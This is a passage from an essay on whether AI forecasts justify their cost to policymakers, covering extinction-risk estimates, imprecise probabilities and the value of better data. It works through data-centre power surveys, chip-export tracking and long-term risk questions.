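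Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent. About a thousand questions on such events would then be enough with either score. That is a lot, but an organiser could collect them. The stronger objection is that none of them would be about anything like extinction from AI, so skill at answering them might not carry over to questions about extinction.

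Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. If someone does use the estimates, an extremely bad outcome can dominate the calculation, so that even a 1 per cent chance of losing billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development.

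The essay favours government policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader commented that the risk could also be high, and that the policies should do some good in that case too. This is a serious difficulty for the essay, because it rejects restrictions on AI development and suggests they would probably increase the risk. Like the risk estimates, that is a judgement about an unprecedented future, and it needs the same kind of justification.

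The cost-loss model helps show why governments can't entirely avoid judging how likely a loss is. If a restriction costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth having when the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent. A government that rejects it is acting as if the chance is lower, whether or not it publishes a number. It could still reject the restriction because it can't justify the decision to the people it would burden, but that objection is about legitimacy and would apply even if the forecast were accurate.

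*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities. Hickman, who works at Metaculus, argues that numbers make forecasters accountable, because others can see who has been right about AI's progress, and that they work well alongside scenarios. This is convincing for events that people can check within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, as long as the milestone means something. They accepted a 96 per cent forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it had little meaning for policy because the question defined parity by exam results.

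The two sides therefore disagree less about capability timelines than about extinction. A government could use forecasts of whether AI will find serious software flaws by next year, and later check whose were most accurate, without accepting anyone's estimate for 2100.

### How narrow should a stated probability be?

The economist Charles Manski has criticised a more general habit, which he calls "incredible certitude". In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he cites the US Congressional Budget Office, which predicted in March 2010 that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The prediction depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond, but the office gave a single figure with no range. Manski argues that analysts can nearly always reach a more exact conclusion by making stronger assumptions, but that doing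 so makes the conclusion less believable.

Politicians often want a single figure anyway. Manski retells a story, perhaps invented, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle. But if another reasonable assumption would reverse the decision, that is what officials most need to know, and a single figure hides it.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities. A forecaster might have good reasons to think advanced AI is more likely than not to arrive before 2060, but no reason to prefer 2040 to 2045 as the median. On one view, the forecaster should give the whole range of medians the evidence allows. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability.

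Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of advanced AI within five years at 15 to 40 per cent and can't narrow it further. The safety measures in the earlier example would prevent a loss of 20. If they cost 1, they are worth approving at any chance above 5 per cent, so the forecast is precise enough. If they cost 6, the threshold is 30 per cent, which falls inside the range, so the forecast is too imprecise to determine whether to approve them.

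The government could then compare regrets. If it adopts the more expensive measures and the chance is really 15 per cent, it pays 6 to avoid an expected loss of 3, a regret of 3. If it rejects them and the chance is 40 per cent, it saves 6 but suffers an expected loss of 8, a regret of 2. Rejecting them therefore has the smaller maximum regret. But if the top of the range were 50 per cent, the maximum regret from rejecting them would rise to 4, and the government should adopt them. A forecaster who can't choose between 20 and 25 per cent may find it just as hard to choose between 40 and 50 per cent for the top of the range.

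Wide ranges also have drawbacks. Friedman and colleagues found that the best forecasters lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers rounded their probabilities, at least on questions that closed within months. A forecaster can also use a wide range to avoid being wrong. Someone who gives a 1 to 90 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2030 tells officials almost nothing, and whatever happens, officials will learn little about that forecaster's skill.

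## When is a better forecast worth paying for?

If officials have a forecast of 15 to 40 per cent and a threshold of 30 per cent, they can choose the plan with the smaller regret or pay someone to narrow the range. Paying makes sense only if the narrower forecast could change what they do, would arrive in time and would cost less than the mistakes it prevents.

### Five questions to ask first

1. What is the decision, and what are the options?
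2. At what forecast value does the best option change?
3. Does the present range include that value?
4. Could better data arrive before someone has to decide?
5. Is the expected improvement worth more than the data cost, including the cost of waiting for them?

Decision makers can usually answer the first three questions with the forecast they already have. If its range doesn't include the threshold, they don't need a better forecast.

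Suppose a utility is deciding whether to order a 500 MW gas plant for a group of data centres that haven't signed contracts. At $2.4 million per megawatt, the plant costs $1.2 billion. If the data centres come, the region will be $600 million better off with the plant than without it. If they don't, the utility will have wasted $600 million, because its other customers need only half the plant. (All the numbers in this example except the price per megawatt are invented.)

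The utility should build if the data centres are more than 50 per cent likely to come. Its planners put the chance between 45 and 75 per cent, with a best guess of 60, so the range includes the threshold. At 60 per cent, building now is worth $120 million on average. If the planners could find out today whether the data centres were coming, the average would rise to $360 million, so no investigation is worth more than $240 million.

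They can wait a year and ask the developers to sign contracts with minimum bills. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the developers will sign if they are going to build, and a 20 per cent chance if they aren't. Over the year the plant's price rises by $120 million, and if the developers are going to build, the region also loses $100 million of benefits.

| After a year of checking | Probability | Result compared with no plant |
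|---|---|---|
| The developers sign and the data centres come | 54 per cent | $380 million gain |
| The developers don't sign, but would have come | 6 per cent | 0 |
| The developers sign, but the data centres never come | 8 per cent | $720 million loss |
| The developers don't sign and wouldn't have come | 32 per cent | 0 |

The average is about $148 million, so checking first beats building now by $28 million, a small margin for a $1.2 billion plant. If the lost year cost the region more than about $150 million instead of $100 million, the utility should build now.

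The best choice also depends on the starting probability that the data centres come. The utility should check first if that probability is between 30 and 64 per cent, build immediately if it is higher, and do neither if it is lower. If the true chance is 75 per cent, a year of checking costs the utility about $80 million on average.

The utility may do better by reducing the cost of waiting. Suppose it can pay a $20 million fee to reserve a turbine at today's price and shorten the delay to six months. Checking is then worth $229 million on average, $81 million more than before, even though the fee provides no information about the data centres.

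### Questions that don't affect the decision

The governor of Texas stopped approvals for an audit, and developers bore the cost of waiting. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026), the audit's survey went to 247 projects of at least 75 MW and 214 smaller ones. It covered electricity, but also financial assistance, ownership, cooling and community effects. Ed Hirs, an energy fellow at the University of Houston, said it went beyond what the grid operator needed to decide which projects to connect.

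The state could have lifted the pause once it had the answers that affected connections, and collected the rest later for legislators, who may have good uses for them. Engineers can work out whether the grid can carry a developer's load before the developer explains its tax breaks, and ERCOT was already verifying the Batch Zero projects separately.

The decision may also change before anyone uses the results. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium on data centres, KEDT reports. If she imposes one, knowing which projects are ready to build won't affect which can connect while it lasts.

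### Counting the electricity data centres use

The United States has no official count of how much electricity its data centres use. Federal surveys of utilities sort sales into broad groups such as residential and commercial, as Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* explains. A Harvard-led team used the locations and sizes of 403 very large data centres to estimate that they consume about 82 TWh a year, or 2 per cent of the country's electricity. The Virginia sites in its sample accounted for about 15 per cent of the state's electricity sales. Dominion, the largest supplier there, puts data centres at 28 per cent of its own Virginia sales. The two percentages cover different areas and sets of data centres, so the gap between them doesn't measure the team's error.

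The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, began filling this gap in March 2026 with three pilot studies. It asked 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, to each report on at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). Answers were voluntary. The agency had reason to be cautious, because it had halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency mines after two companies sued, as Kearney reports. Its administrator later told senators that it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

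On 27 November EIA proposed a yearly national survey of data centres with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses, which would take 12,200 hours in total and cost respondents about $1.16 million. That is about $830 per response. The notice doesn't make clear whether answering would be compulsory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

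The survey would be well worth its cost if it improved even a few decisions about power plants. In RMI's low-demand case, a correct forecast saved one medium-sized utility $700 million a year. A one-in-600 chance of saving that amount for a single year would cover respondents' costs, though not EIA's.

But EIA would publish only totals, and the 2027 survey would cover 2026. National forecasters could use the survey to establish current demand, which matters because estimates for 2024 range from 9 to 42 GW. A utility would learn little about which of its queued applicants will build.

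That utility would get more from a record of what happened to earlier requests. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October the US Department of Energy urged regulators to support continuous tracking of whether projects enter service, shrink, are delayed or are dropped. After a few years, planners could use a measured rate instead of guessing that 10 per cent of early enquiries become data centres. Federal regulators have also approved a register to which utilities must report customers of 50 MW or more, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). If the register includes projects that are still applying and names the company behind each one, it could reveal duplicate requests that individual utilities can't see.

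According to the same report, Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would add computing sites to one of EIA's regular surveys. A separate House bill, introduced in June, would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental effects every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The House bill provides no extra money for the work and hadn't passed by late November.

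Since 2024, the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use. The European Commission wanted the data mainly to rate data centres' efficiency and consider minimum standards. The data can show whether a site wastes power, but they are less useful to a grid operator deciding whether to build a power line for a site that doesn't exist yet. The cost to each company should be modest, since operators already meter most of what they report.

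Governments can also stop collecting data that are no longer useful enough. EIA has proposed dropping a survey of solar-panel shipments because it judged the data no longer worth the burden of collecting and publishing them. It could apply the same test to the data-centre survey after a few years.

### Tracking chips, AI research and longer tasks

American officials who license chip sales to China could require sellers to report each delivery in a monthly filing. The 2026 licensing tables showed how many chips the government had approved but not how many had arrived, which was far fewer. Sellers already keep invoices, so the reports would cost little. They would help officials decide whether to approve more sales or find out why earlier ones hadn't gone through.

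Finding smuggled chips is harder. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a signal and gets the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light, so it can't be in mainland China.

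A more exact total of smuggled chips would change few decisions about export controls. Location checks could instead show which buyer's chips had moved, so officials would know whom to stop supplying. The checks would require some engineering work from chipmakers and reduce customers' privacy somewhat, and they couldn't find older chips that don't support them.

Sarma and colleagues think the most important signal for decisions about advanced AI is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They suggest that governments should rethink plans based on long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of that research. The best evidence is in AI companies' productivity figures and records of code changes, which outsiders can't normally see. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that a company can let outside researchers examine such data, but Anthropic then kept much of the evidence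 from the public.

The main risk to a company is that reporting could expose its secrets. A company that reports when its competitors don't may also attract regulation. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest an industry agreement, or a trusted group that collects figures from every company in a standard form. Even good figures would need careful interpretation, because a company might automate more of its research just to keep progress going at the same pace.

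Governments could also pay for AI tests with longer tasks, which they would need for any trigger above METR's 16-hour limit. Suppose a new set has 40 tasks that each take a month, and three people complete each one at $100 an hour. Their wages would come to about $2 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks or running models on them. That is a small amount for a government considering safeguards that cost hundreds of millions.

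Time is a bigger problem than money. At METR's fastest doubling rate, a test that takes a year to build could be too easy by the time it is ready. Older tests also became too easy. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to be difficult when it came out in 2020, and GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86 per cent, close to human experts.

Sarma and colleagues recommend steady funding for new questions and for tests that developers can't see in advance, run by people outside the leading AI companies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results.

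### Finding better questions to forecast

Someone worried about the long-term risks of AI might learn something about them from events before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for the most informative of these events in a study it ran from May 2022 to October 2023, reported in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It interviewed 21 experts on AI and large-scale risks and 3 superforecasters. It asked each person to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then to name earlier events that would change that estimate.

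The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with definite rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't. A question scored well if the answer was expected to change their beliefs a lot, so a question about a very alarming event scored badly if the event was almost certain not to happen.

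Seven of the superforecasters also rated popular questions from forecasting websites. For some of these questions, the table shows how much of their uncertainty about extinction they expected the answer to remove.

| Event | Source of the question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34 per cent |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, homes or jobs | Interviews | 3.55 per cent |
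| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68 per cent |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Website | 0.27 per cent |
| "Human-machine intelligence parity" | Website | 0.14 per cent |
| A language model reaches a set standard at chess | Website | 0.00 per cent |

Of the 13 interview questions in the comparison, 9 were more informative than any of the 10 website questions. Among questions that would have an answer in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

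The comparison favours the interview method, because the websites' questions weren't chosen to predict extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't treat results from seven or eight people as decisive. The raters were also mostly sceptical about AI risk. A small group of worried experts expected to learn far more than the sceptics from whether anyone builds a well-aligned AGI by 2070 (a score of 14.71 per cent, against 0.37 per cent for the sceptics). The choice of what to forecast therefore depends on whose views the answer is meant to change.

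The worried experts also found the later questions more informative, at 5.9 per cent on average compared with 0.63 per cent for the 2030 questions, but the later questions are little help to a government that has to act before 2030.

The study's "value of information" also measures how much an answer changes beliefs, not how much it improves a decision. If you would support a restriction whenever the chance of extinction is above 1 per cent, an answer that could only move your estimate to 2 or 6 per cent has no value for that decision.

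The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues held more than 20 interviews and found experts less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. They recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, perhaps with help from language models. It might take a government even less work to start by asking officials what answer would make them change a plan.

### Why officials don't use forecasts

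In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2023), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz asked national security professionals why American intelligence agencies hadn't regularly included crowd forecasts in their reporting, even though these were often more accurate than traditional analysis. The main reasons were bureaucratic politics, decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and limited knowledge of what the forecasting systems could do. More accurate forecasts wouldn't remove any of these obstacles.

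Sarma and colleagues think officials also neglect forecasts because few are conditional on policies. For example, a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year doesn't show whether a new security rule would help. The chance might be 20 per cent with or without the rule, or it might be 30 per cent without it and 10 per cent with it. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the rule is worth nothing in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

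Officials may mistake a conditional forecast for an estimate of a rule's effect. Governments are more likely to pass strict rules when the danger looks serious, so a forecaster might expect more attacks with the rule than without it, even if the rule works. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask whether the events in their study would cause extinction or only signal it, which is fine for spotting warning signs but not for choosing policies. An official could reduce the problem by asking forecasters what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to adopt the rule.

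There is also little evidence that people make conditional forecasts well. At first, many of McCaslin and colleagues' raters gave answers that implied both an event and extinction were more likely to happen than extinction with or without the event, which is impossible. Someone would have to check the forecasts for such mistakes before officials relied on them.

Officials also need someone whose job is to bring forecasts into their plans. Sarma and colleagues say this rarely happens without direction from senior staff. An agency could require every large proposal to name the forecast it depends on and the value that would change the recommendation. This would take little effort and would show forecasters which numbers to work on.

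### Is there too much AI forecasting?

Critics can point to how little has changed. For Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a panel of experts rated possible research topics, and one of the highest priorities was making forecasts useful for action. Six years later Sarma and colleagues were still recommending the same thing. (The panel was small: 15 of the 32 people invited took part, and 12 rated the topics.)

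Critics can also argue that much of the effort goes into the wrong questions. Popular questions on forecasting websites are often interesting but, by McCaslin and colleagues' measure, not very informative about long-term risk. In Cook's spending model, changing the weights on two timelines by less than 10 percentage points made little or no difference. A funder would probably gain little from another forecast that moves the expected date of AGI by a few months, and might do better to pay for a test of today's models or a survey of data centres.

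Defenders can reply that forecasting is cheap compared with the decisions it might improve. A $5 million programme breaks even if it has a 1 per cent chance of improving some decision by $500 million, less than RMI's utility would save in a single year. Forecasts that anyone can read may also merit public funding, since each reader gains too little to pay for them alone. If independent forecasters lost their funding, AI companies would go on publishing predictions about their own technology with fewer people to check them. Sarma and colleagues found that most of the influential models of AI timelines were each built by one person or team, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results.

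That defence is too easy to make, because a 1 per cent chance of a very large benefit would justify almost any programme. Funders need evidence that forecasts change decisions. Xu and colleagues propose a standard for business planning tools that would also suit forecasting programmes. A new tool gets credit only if people had a chance to use it, it changed what they did, and the change helped. To test this, an agency could write down its plan before reading a forecast and again afterwards. If 50 forecasts changed no plans, the programme would be hard to defend, however accurate the forecasts were. But if two of them stopped a utility from building unneeded plants, the savings could cover the cost of the other 48.

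On current evidence, funders have a better case for paying for measurements, checks on influential models, and forecasts for a specific decision than for paying for more estimates of when AGI will arrive.
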